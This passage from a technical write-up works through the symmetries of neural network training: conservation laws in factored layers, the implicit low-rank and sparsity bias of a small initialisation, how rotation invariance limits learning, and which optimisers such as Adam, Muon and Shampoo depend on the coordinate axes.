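The norm also affects which minima are stable. The sharpness of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, gradient descent overshoots further with each step if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. For rescalable weights the second derivatives shrink in proportion to 1/‖w‖². If S is the sharpness at length one, the minimum is therefore stable only when

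S < 2‖w‖²/η

When a minimum is too sharp for the current norm, the weights oscillate around it, and the large gradients lengthen w until the oscillation stops. With normalisation, this reduces the sharpness in the raw weights even though the loss does not depend on the length of w. Weight decay shortens w, which lowers the limit on S, so a sharp minimum repeatedly becomes unstable while a flat one remains stable at a smaller norm. This is a reason to expect training with normalisation and weight decay to drift towards directions with smaller S, although the stability condition alone does not prove that it does so.

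### Rotation restricts the velocity but conserves nothing

Take a model whose loss depends on two matrices U and V only through W = UVᵀ, as the attention scores depend on the query and key matrices. Rotating both factors to UQ and VQ leaves W unchanged. A very small rotation moves the factors in the direction (UΩ, VΩ), where Ω is antisymmetric. The lemma holds for every such Ω, which amounts to the condition that the matrix

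Uᵀ(dU/dt) + Vᵀ(dV/dt)

is symmetric throughout training. Gradient flow never moves along the set of rotated copies of the current weights.

This condition restricts the velocity but does not determine the final position. In the standard example, a falling cat has no angular momentum at any point in its fall, yet it turns over and lands on its feet by changing shape. The factors change shape in a similar sense as the loss decreases. Two paths that start from the same weights, obey the condition throughout and end at the same W can therefore end at different rotated copies.

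### Factored layers stay balanced

Replacing U with US and V with V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged for any invertible S. These transformations include stretches as well as rotations, and stretches, unlike rotations, give conserved quantities.

In the simplest case, each factor is a single number and the loss is ½(uv − 20)². Multiplying u by c and dividing v by c leaves the loss unchanged. The direction of this symmetry is (u, −v), so gradient flow conserves u² − v². Starting from (3, 0), where u² − v² is 9, the flow ends at (5, 4). Starting from (1, 1), it ends at about (4.47, 4.47). The product is 20 at both endpoints, but the individual values of u and v depend on the starting point. The same conservation law holds for a ReLU neuron, with the squared norm of its incoming weights in place of u² and that of its outgoing weights in place of v².

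Finite steps break the conservation law. One step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r = uv − 20 is the current error, so the difference shrinks as long as the steps are not too large. Zhao and colleagues report this kind of exponential shrinking in experiments with large learning rates. They also report a proof that the noise in SGD favours balanced solutions in losses with this rescaling symmetry.

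For matrices, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The chain rule gives dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −GᵀU. Then

d(UᵀU)/dt = −(UᵀGV + VᵀGᵀU) = d(VᵀV)/dt

so gradient flow conserves every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV. Theorists call the factors balanced when this matrix is zero. Factors that start close to zero are nearly balanced, and under gradient flow they stay that way.

This law comes from the symmetric directions in S, not from the rotations. If U and V have k columns, S has k² free entries, which give k(k + 1)/2 symmetric directions and k(k − 1)/2 rotations. Each symmetric direction produces a conserved quantity, while the rotations produce none. Nguyen and Montúfar work out the case of 2 × 2 factors, where there are four independent symmetries but the complete list of conserved quantities has only three, all from UᵀU − VᵀV.

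The number of conserved quantities differs greatly between the parts of a transformer. In a head with 64 coordinates and no RoPE, the query-key symmetry gives 2,080. With RoPE, only the rescaling of each pair of coordinates contributes, which leaves 32. In a residual stream of width 1,280 under RMSNorm without gains, the rotations form an 818,560-dimensional family but give no conserved quantities. The stream's only conserved quantity comes from its overall scale.

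### Weight decay on factors penalises rank

Weight decay, which had no direct effect on the function computed by normalised weights, does have one here. In the loss it corresponds to the penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), with Frobenius norms. For single numbers with a fixed product uv = σ > 0, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is σ, at u = v. The matrix version is

½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) ≥ ‖W‖_*

where ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. To prove it, write W = PΣRᵀ with P and R orthogonal and Σ the diagonal matrix of singular values. The sum of the singular values is the dot product of PᵀU and RᵀV, which cannot exceed ‖U‖‖V‖, and this in turn cannot exceed ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²). Balanced factors reach equality. Weight decay also pushes the factors towards balance, since under gradient flow it makes UᵀU − VᵀV shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt).

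Once the factors have adjusted, the penalty on W is λ‖W‖_*. If W is a single weight matrix, weight decay penalises the two earlier matrices, with singular values (3, 4) and (5, 0), equally, by 12.5λ. If W is a product of two factors, the penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty. The query-key and value-output products in an attention head both have this form, so ordinary weight decay on the four matrices favours low rank in the two products. This calculation assumes that the optimiser minimises the sum of loss and penalty. Adam with decoupled weight decay does not do exactly this, because it shrinks the weights in a separate operation.

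### Why a small start favours low rank

Gradient descent on a factored model tends towards low-rank solutions even without weight decay, if it starts near zero. Most of this work uses matrix completion as its test problem, where the model has to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. Many matrices fit the known entries, but if the true matrix has low rank, a preference for low rank recovers it.

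The preference arises because large singular values grow faster than small ones. In a balanced factorisation, each factor holds the square root of every singular value σ. The gradient for one factor contains the other factor, so each square root grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and σ does too. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the rate for a product of N matrices:

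dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) p

Here p measures how strongly the loss pulls W in the direction of that singular value's pair of singular vectors. When p is equal for two singular values of 1 and 0.01, they grow at the same speed with a single matrix (N = 1), but the smaller one grows 100 times more slowly with two factors and about 460 times more slowly with three.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, analyse training from the start in the symmetric case W = UUᵀ. While W is close to zero, the negative gradient with respect to W is nearly a constant matrix M, so dU/dt ≈ MU. The part of U along each eigenvector of M then grows as e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue. The part with the largest μ soon becomes much larger than the others, and W becomes approximately rank one.

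To see what happens next, suppose that the whole target matrix is known and has eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂ > …, and let W start at a small multiple α of the identity. Every eigenvalue of W then follows

dσᵢ/dt = 2σᵢ(μᵢ − σᵢ)

This is the logistic growth equation. The eigenvalue stays near zero for a long time, rises suddenly at about t = ln(1/α)/(2μᵢ), and levels off at μᵢ. For targets of 4 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the two rises come at t = 1.7 and t = 6.9. At t = 3 the first eigenvalue is within 0.001 of its target, while the second is still about 0.0004. Training W directly gives dσᵢ/dt = μᵢ − σᵢ instead, so at any time both eigenvalues have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets.

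When only some entries of a matrix are known, training can stop as soon as a low-rank matrix fits them, before the other singular values have grown. Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start is in general equivalent to a procedure called Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which first minimises the loss over matrices of rank one. If the result is not a global minimum, the procedure adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then minimises over matrices of rank two, and so on for higher ranks. Their result assumes, among other things, that this direction is unique at each stage.

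Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. The factors were full-sized, so nothing in the model limited the rank. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing ones much more accurately than products of two. All depths did well when many entries were known. In models trained on 10,000 entries from a 943 × 1,682 table of film ratings, the singular values also moved slowly at first and then quickly, with a more abrupt change at greater depth.

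How far this applies to real networks depends on the starting scale. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) summarises earlier findings that with large initial weights, training typically behaves like that of a linear model, without the stage-by-stage growth. Li and colleagues find that deeper products need a less extreme starting scale, so they expect the effect to be more common in practice for deep models. The optimiser also matters, since the low-rank preference disappears under Adam in Singh's experiments.

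### Why the nuclear norm does not explain it

A preference for low rank resembles a preference for a small nuclear norm, and theorists once hoped that the two were the same. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if its steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. They proved this for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. A measurement here is the dot product of W with a known matrix, such as reading off a single entry. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) notes that for general rectangular matrices the evidence points to some form of rank minimisation instead.

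Arora and colleagues give two arguments against the conjecture. First, they extended the proof for commuting measurements to products of any depth. If that result held in general, depth would make no difference, but it did in their experiments. Second, they compared the trained matrices with the solutions of smallest nuclear norm. The two agreed when many entries were known, where the matrix of smallest nuclear norm is also the matrix of lowest rank. When few entries were known, gradient descent found matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than those solutions. Using smaller initial weights in the two-factor model lowered its effective rank further, so starting too far from zero does not explain the discrepancy.

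Li and colleagues then constructed a counterexample to the conjecture. They also cite a proof by Razin and Cohen that, in some matrix completion problems, the rank falls during training while every norm grows without limit. A 2 × 2 matrix shows how this can happen. If the data require both off-diagonal entries to be 1 and the lower right entry to be 0, but leave the upper left entry x free, every solution has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 they are 1 and 1, which gives the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is about 10.2, but the matrix is close to rank one.

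Gradient flow on two factors, started from a small multiple of the identity, makes the upper left entry, x, grow large. The determinant starts positive and stays positive, because a singular value that changes at a rate proportional to its size can approach zero but never cross it. The product of the diagonal entries must therefore stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the loss approaches zero, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the lower right entry approaches 0, so x must grow without limit. For example, when the off-diagonal entries are both 0.99 and the lower right entry is 0.01, x is already above 98.

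So the nuclear norm is not the function R whose minimum would predict the endpoint of training, and in this example no other norm is either. The stage-by-stage description predicts more, but it describes a procedure rather than a single quantity that training minimises.

### A parametrisation with axes

A full factorisation can find low rank in any directions that the data call for. A diagonal parametrisation, in which every weight is a separate combination of two parameters, ties the same kind of growth to the coordinate axes. Let

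wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

with all uᵢ and vᵢ starting at α, so that every wᵢ starts at zero. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ, then duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ, and both parameters change exponentially. (A product wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ behaves similarly, because it is also a difference of two squares.)

In the example where the data impose only w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the second gradient is always twice the first. The weights are therefore

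w₁ = α²(e^s − e^(−s)), w₂ = α²(e^(2s) − e^(−2s))

where s grows until the constraint holds. The endpoint depends on α:

| Starting value α | Final weights | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 |

A large start leads to the same solution as plain gradient descent, (1, 2), and a small start leads to nearly (0, 2.5), the solution of smallest L1 norm. The small start has this effect because the two weights grow at different rates, which hardly matters when the start is large. For α = 0.01, the second weight has to grow to about 25,000 times α², and by then the first has grown to only about 158 times α², the square root of that factor.

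This solution depends on the coordinates. If we write the same problem in rotated coordinates with an axis along (1, 2), the diagonal model reaches (1, 2) for every α, because that solution then has only one nonzero entry. Gradient descent is the same in both cases, so the preferred axes come from the parametrisation, which allows each coordinate to be rescaled separately but not mixed with the others.

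The commuting case of the nuclear norm conjecture is this calculation in another form. Commuting symmetric measurement matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which stay fixed during training, so gradient flow changes only the eigenvalues of the learned matrix. Each eigenvalue is a square and so can't be negative, which means the L1 norm of the eigenvalues equals the nuclear norm of the matrix. When the measurements don't commute, the eigenvectors rotate during training and the argument no longer applies.

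The gains of a normalisation layer are also a partly diagonal parametrisation. Each gain gᵢ multiplies row i of the next matrix, and gradient flow conserves the difference between gᵢ² and the squared norm of that row. If several matrices take the layer's output as input, the squared norms of row i are summed over all of them. But gains usually start at one, and the table shows strong sparsity only for initialisations near zero.

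### The cost of having no axes

The diagonal model has an advantage when the right answer is sparse along the given axes, for example when only one of d input features matters. A learning algorithm is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Such an algorithm cannot benefit from the answer lying on an axis, because it must perform equally well after a rotation that moves the answer off the axis.

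*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proved that for any rotation-invariant algorithm there is a problem with d features in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, yet the algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε to bring its error rate below ε. Good feature selection methods need a number proportional to log d. In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, logistic regression with an L1 penalty kept a low error rate even with 1,000 features. With an L2 penalty, which is rotation-invariant, the error rate rapidly approached 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, as the number of features grew.

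This bound can apply to neural networks. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, show that a network is rotation-invariant if its first layer is fully connected, starts from a rotation-invariant distribution such as independent Gaussians of equal variance, and trains by gradient descent. The gradient for each first-layer neuron is a multiple of the input, so if the inputs and the starting weights rotate together, every update rotates with them. The rotation therefore leaves the dot products between weights and inputs unchanged, and the later layers receive the same values. Rotating the starting weights makes no statistical difference because their distribution is the same in every direction.

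The lower bound uses d mutually perpendicular inputs with entries of ±1, and a label equal to one of the features. A rotation can place each input on its own axis, so a rotation-invariant algorithm must make the same predictions as if every example were a separate symbol with an unrelated label. After training on k examples, it has no information about the labels of the other d − k and can do no better than predict zero for them. The average squared error over all d examples is therefore at least 1 − k/d, which is still one half after training on half the examples.

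An earlier result gives an error of about (log d)/k for the diagonal model trained by gradient descent. That result requires inputs between 0 and 1, for which the lower bound for rotation-invariant networks becomes ¼(1 − k/(d − 1)). With d = 1,024 and k = 100, this lower bound is 0.23, while the diagonal model's error is about 0.07, taking natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

These bounds become empty once there are as many examples as features, since ordinary linear regression then finds the answer exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that noise in the labels brings the handicap back. If every one of d perpendicular inputs appears m times, with fresh noise of variance σ² in each label, the expected error of a rotation-invariant algorithm is at least

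((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

For d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and m = 10, the lower bound on the error is 0.09 after 10,000 examples, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The proof compares the algorithm with the best possible predictor for a randomly rotated version of the problem. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same loss on every rotated version, so its loss on the original problem cannot be lower than that predictor's.

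The noise can come from sampling the labels, even when the data contain no errors. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies classification with Gaussian inputs, where s of the d features determine the probability of each label. Rotation invariance is no obstacle if the learner receives these probabilities and has more examples than features. If it instead receives labels drawn at random with those probabilities, a rotation invariant learner's expected loss after n examples exceeds the best possible by at least the order of (d − 1)/n. Gradient descent on the diagonal model, stopped at the right time, reduces this excess to the order of (s log d)/n. For d = 1,000 and s = 5, the ratio is about 29, again ignoring constants.

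Depending on the axes does not guarantee an advantage, though. Warmuth and colleagues (2024) also trace the paths of different optimisers in problems with more examples than features, where all of them end at the same minimum. The diagonal model passes very close to the sparse answer before it starts to fit the noise, so stopping early works well. Adam is not rotation-invariant, so the lower bounds do not apply to it, but on these problems its dependence on the axes bends its path away from the sparse answer, and it fits the noise before the signal.

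All of these results concern the axes of the input data, where a coordinate can have its own meaning, such as a patient's age. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning before training, and the layers that read from it can adapt to a feature in any direction. The bounds therefore give no reason to think that a transformer would need fewer training examples if its residual stream had preferred axes.

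## Theory: why Adam depends on the axes and gradient descent does not

If a few residual-stream coordinates stand out in a network trained without gains, something in the training procedure is probably the cause. A short proof rules out gradient descent, provided the random starting weights also treat all directions alike, but the proof does not work for Adam.

### Gradient descent turns with its starting point

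Let θ be a row vector of weights, and let Q be a rotation that is a symmetry of the loss, so that L(θQ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives ∇L(θQ)Qᵀ = ∇L(θ), and multiplying by Q from the right gives

∇L(θQ) = ∇L(θ)Q

The gradient at the rotated weights is therefore the rotated gradient. If one run starts at θ₀ and another at θ₀Q, the first step takes the second run to

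θ₀Q − η∇L(θ₀Q) = (θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀))Q = θ₁Q

which is the rotated copy of the first run's new position. The same argument applies at every later step. Since the rotation doesn't change the network's function, the two runs compute the same function throughout training.

Random batches do not affect this if both runs see the same batches in the same order, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetry. Maes and colleagues assume identical batch sequences in their version of the proof. Weight decay also commutes with the rotation, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. So does clipping the whole gradient to a maximum length, because a rotation preserves lengths.

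### One step of Adam

Ignoring ε, Adam's first step divides each nonzero entry of the gradient by its absolute value. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is −α(1, 1). If we rotate the axes using the matrix with rows (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95), the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam's step becomes −α(1, 0). In the original coordinates, this step is −α(0.95, 0.32), which points directly opposite the gradient. The two Adam steps are 27 degrees apart only because we chose different axes. Gradient descent steps directly opposite the gradient in both cases.

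The proof fails for Adam because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. Suppose a rotation takes the gradient (3, 1) to (√10, 0). The squares of the rotated gradient are (10, 0), but rotating the original squares, (9, 1), gives (8.85, −1.90), which cannot be an average of squares because it contains a negative number. A signed permutation doesn't cause this problem. If it takes (3, 1) to (1, −3), the squares become (1, 9), which are the original squares in the new order.

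With Adam, the choice of axes affects the network's function as well as its weights. In an example from Singh, the model's output is the dot product of two weight vectors u and v, and the loss is half the square of that output. If both vectors start at (1, 0), the output is 1, and one Adam step of size 0.1 lowers it to 0.81. If both start at (0.71, 0.71), the output is again 1, but the same Adam step lowers it to 0.74. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.81 from both starting points.

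Replacing the division with some other coordinate-wise function φ would not help. A rotation by the angle a can turn the gradient (x, 0) into (x cos a, x sin a). For the updates to rotate in the same way, φ has to satisfy

φ(x cos a) = φ(x) cos a

for every a. (This uses φ(0) = 0, which holds because every rotation leaves a zero gradient unchanged and must therefore do the same to its update.) Halving an entry must then halve its update, so φ can only multiply by a constant, which is gradient descent. By this argument, Singh shows that several other optimisers also break the symmetry on their first step. They are RMSProp, which is similar to Adam without the averaged gradient, signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and Lion, which uses the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients.

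### From a symmetric start to a symmetric result

Let T(θ₀) be the weights that training reaches from the starting weights θ₀. For an equivariant optimiser, T(θ₀Q) = T(θ₀)Q for any rotation Q. Suppose the starting weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. Then θ₀Q is as likely a starting point as θ₀, so T(θ₀)Q is as likely an outcome as T(θ₀). The distribution of trained networks is therefore also unchanged by rotation.

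An individual network can still have special directions. For example, its stream vectors may share a large common component, but the direction of that component will be random relative to the axes. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the largest coordinate of a random direction is typically about 3.5 times the root mean square of the coordinates, so an outlier channel as large as those Dettmers observed would be practically impossible.

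Under Adam, the same argument holds only for signed permutations. It implies that coordinate 7 is as likely to become an outlier as coordinate 700, so the position of the outliers should vary with the random seed. It doesn't imply that the axes behave like other directions. Outlier channels are therefore possible under Adam, but the argument doesn't show that they will appear.

The conclusion about equivariant optimisers holds only if every part of the training setup respects the rotation. Gains and fixed sinusoidal position vectors break the symmetry, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction reduces it. Starting weights drawn uniformly from an interval also break it, because they fill a cube, which has corners. So does numerical rounding, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Biases can rotate with the other weights, but Singh's tests on attention heads rotate only the query and key matrices.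 Singh therefore removes the biases, along with a normalisation layer that some models apply to queries and keys.

### A test for update rules

Suppose the rotation acts on a weight matrix from the right, so that its gradient G becomes GQ. Singh, adapting a result by Villar and colleagues, characterises every equivariant rule that uses only the current gradient. A rule Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for all rotations exactly when it has the form

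Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

where H is any function that turns GGᵀ into another matrix. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G.

One half of the proof follows from (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, which means that rotating G leaves H unchanged and rotates the update. The other half uses the reflection that keeps the rows of G in place and flips every direction perpendicular to those rows. This reflection doesn't change G, so it can't change the update either. Each row of the update must therefore be a linear combination of the rows of G. The coefficients can depend only on GGᵀ, because any two gradients with the same GGᵀ are rotated copies of each other.

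If G has a single row, GGᵀ is its squared length and H is a number. For the gradient (3, 1), an equivariant rule can set the length of the step along (3, 1), but it cannot step along (1, 1) as Adam does.

Many optimisers are versions of steepest descent under some norm, which gives a quicker test of whether they depend on the axes. In Gong and colleagues' formulation, the optimiser finds the matrix Z with ‖Z‖ ≤ 1 that has the largest dot product with G, and steps in the opposite direction. Under the L2 norm, Z is parallel to G. Under the max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, the allowed vectors in two dimensions fill a square. If G is (3, 1), Z is the corner (1, 1), so this norm gives signSGD and Adam's first step.

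A norm passes Singh's test if rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm. The L2 norm passes, but the max-norm fails because it is 3 for (3, 1) and 3.16 for the rotated copy (3.16, 0). Every norm that passes gives an equivariant optimiser, as long as the optimiser resolves ties equivariantly. The converse doesn't hold, because some equivariant rules do not come from any norm.

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, corresponds to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. Rotations preserve singular values, so Muon is equivariant under them. If the gradient has singular value decomposition G = AΣBᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, idealised Muon steps along ABᵀ, which keeps the singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to one. The rotated gradient is GQ = AΣ(QᵀB)ᵀ, so the step becomes ABᵀQ, which is the original step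 rotated by Q. Practical Muon applies this operation to a running average of gradients and approximates it with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, each of which applies a polynomial. Each term of the polynomial is a power of GGᵀ times G, so the approximation is also exactly equivariant.

### Rows, columns and shared statistics

An optimiser can be equivariant to rotations on one side of a matrix but not on the other. One example is a rule that divides each row of the gradient by that row's length. In the embedding, each row belongs to a token and rotating the residual stream acts on the columns, so the rule is equivariant. It is not equivariant for a matrix that reads from the stream, because each row there belongs to a stream coordinate and the rule gives each axis its own step size.

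Muon is equivariant on both sides, but Gong and colleagues note that practitioners often use Adam-style updates for the embedding and unembedding. Training as a whole is then not equivariant, and these updates can still single out the residual stream's axes.

Shampoo adapts its step sizes and is nevertheless equivariant. It adds up the matrices GGᵀ and GᵀG over all past steps, calls the sums L and R, and updates by

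(L + λI)^(−1/4) G (R + λI)^(−1/4)

with a small constant λ. Rotating from the right leaves L unchanged and turns R into QᵀRQ, and the extra factors of Q cancel to leave the rotated update. Shampoo uses larger steps in directions where past gradients were small, but it finds these directions from the gradients and does not take them from the axes.

SOAP is an intermediate case that runs Adam in coordinates it computes from the eigenvectors of GGᵀ. In Gong and colleagues' simplified, one-sided form, this removes the dependence on the axes that index the rows, but Adam's division still treats each column separately.

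Adafactor saves memory by storing only the row sums and column sums of the squared gradients. Multiplying the gradient matrix on the right by a rotation preserves the row sums, which are the squared lengths of the rows, but changes the column sums. For a gradient with 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Adafactor's first update to the second row is twice as long as its update to the first. If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees in this way, the two updates have equal length. If Adafactor did not depend on the axes, its update would rotate with the gradient, and the ratio of the lengths would stay the same. Adafactor therefore depends on the axes, even though it keeps no separate statistic for each weight.

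Replacing all the running averages in v with a single running average of the mean squared gradient over all entries makes Adam equivariant, because rotations leave this mean unchanged. The modified optimiser still adapts its step size over time, but uses the same step size for every weight at each step. Singh proves that dividing the gradient by a shared number changes only the speed of gradient flow, not its path. Results about where gradient flow ends, including the preference for low rank from a small initialisation, therefore carry over as long as the modified flow does not stall. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, and Singh relies on numerical checks for the full algorithm with its running averages.

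Giving each weight its own step size changes the path that training takes. Gradient flow on a product UVᵀ conserves the matrix UᵀU − VᵀV, but Singh shows that this matrix can change unless all the weights in both factors share one step size.

### How fast small singular values grow

Equivariant optimisers can still reach different solutions, since H can be any function. When H acts only on the eigenvalues of GGᵀ, the update keeps the gradient's singular vectors and replaces each singular value σ with h(σ). Singh calls h the spectral schedule. For gradient descent, h(σ) = ησ, so larger singular values produce larger updates, while for idealised Muon, h(σ) = η for every σ.

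Muon's schedule can reverse the order in which a factored model learns. In the earlier example, where the target matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1, gradient flow from a small initialisation fits the larger eigenvalue first. With Muon's schedule, the square root of each eigenvalue grows at the constant rate η until it reaches its target. These targets are 2 and 1, so for η = 1 the model fits the smaller eigenvalue at about t = 1 and the larger at about t = 2. This calculation assumes that the model and the target share singular vectors, so that the eigenvalues grow independently.

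Equivariant rules did better as a group in Singh's comparison of nine optimisers, but an equivariant rule that Singh built with a flatter schedule recovered a hidden low-rank matrix less accurately than Adam did.

Adam has no spectral schedule of this kind, because dividing by each weight's own gradient size changes the gradient's singular vectors. The same division also gives weak coordinates relatively large steps, which reduces the head start of the larger singular values. If Adam finds solutions of higher rank than gradient descent, the dependence on the axes may therefore explain only part of the difference. Sharing a single second moment across all weights removes both effects, so separating them requires an equivariant rule that keeps unequal step sizes, such as one that shares the second moment along each row of a factor.

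### Margins under different norms

For classification, theorists have described where each optimiser ends up. A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x with label y = ±1 the score y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the endpoint is described by the direction of w. The margin of w is its smallest score on the training set divided by the norm of w. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin under the L2 norm.

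With the single training example (3, 1) and label +1, the gradient always lies along (3, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. If ε is ignored and the weights start at zero, Adam changes both weights equally and moves along (1, 1), the direction with the largest margin under the max-norm. The two resulting classifiers can classify new inputs differently. For example, the weights (3, 1) give the input (−1, 2) a score of −1, while the weights (1, 1) give it +1.

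In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that Adam maximises the max-norm margin on linearly separable data. They assume that Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, that β₁ ≤ β₂, that no entry of the first gradient is zero, and that the learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. If the learning rate falls as t^(−2/3), their bound on the gap between Adam's margin and the largest possible one shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3).

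Zhang and colleagues also set ε to zero, which changes the solution Adam converges to. With a fixed positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε as the loss approaches zero. Adam then divides every entry of its averaged gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum and converges to the maximum L2-margin solution, as Wang and colleagues showed earlier. Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train long enough for this to matter at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, and that the theory without ε describes practice better.

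The batch size also matters. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the maximum-L2-margin solution. This might happen, for example, when every input entry is +1 or −1. The gradient from a single example then has entries of equal size, so v is the same for every weight and Adam divides every entry by the same amount. For general datasets, they approximate Adam with a simpler algorithm whose norm depends on the data. By contrast, Signum, which takes the sign of the momentum, maximises the max-norm margin at any batch size.

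Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the theory beyond linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For such networks, the norm is the L2 norm for gradient descent with momentum, the max-norm for Adam without ε, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for exact Muon. If Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the remaining parameters, the norm combines the spectral norm and the max-norm, weighted by the ratio of the two learning rates.

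The conclusion is weaker than in the linear case, because the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin but may not have the largest margin overall. The theorem also requires infinitely small steps, a decaying learning rate, and weights whose direction converges with every example correctly classified. It applies to smooth activations such as squared ReLU, but ordinary ReLU needs an extra condition, which Gronich and Vardi's own experiments appear to violate. The theorem does not apply to transformers, because residual connections and softmax attention make them non-homogeneous.

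Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions by training two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. They set Adam's ε to 10⁻²⁰ to keep it negligible. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Signum the largest max-norm margin, followed by Adam. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU, despite the gap in the theory.

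The result for Muon depends on computing ABᵀ exactly. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that practical Muon maximises the margin under the Frobenius norm in linear classification, as gradient descent does. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies five rounds of the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

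to its singular values. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the division leaves tiny singular values, for which only the first term of the polynomial matters. Five rounds then multiply all of them by about 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485, and the update is proportional to the gradient. With the usual ε, this happens only when the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Setting ε to zero does not by itself restore the spectral margin. For a single training example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, the Frobenius solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1 and the spectral solution has equal entries. Wu and colleagues show that a fixed number of rounds can end at a ratio that matches neither. They recover the spectral margin with a simpler cubic polynomial if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training. The difference between the Frobenius and spectral margins does not matter for the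 question of axes, because both norms are rotation-invariant.

The max-norm depends on the axes. It is the magnitude of the largest weight, so the other weights can grow to the same size without increasing the norm, and solutions tend towards corners such as (1, 1), where many weights have equal magnitude. These corners are as far from the axes as possible. The margin theorems confirm that Adam's solution depends on the coordinates, but they give no reason to expect outlier channels, which are a few very large coordinates in the residual stream.

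A preference for corners can make the learned function very sensitive to the orientation of the data. SignSGD turns the gradient (1, 0) into a step along the axis, but turns (0.995, 0.098), less than six degrees away, into a step along the diagonal. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) studies a two-layer ReLU network on two-dimensional data. One class has two clusters, and the other has a single cluster between them, further to the side. The best boundary for this data is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had already shown that gradient descent learns a straight boundary on such data, while signSGD learns a bent one close to the best.

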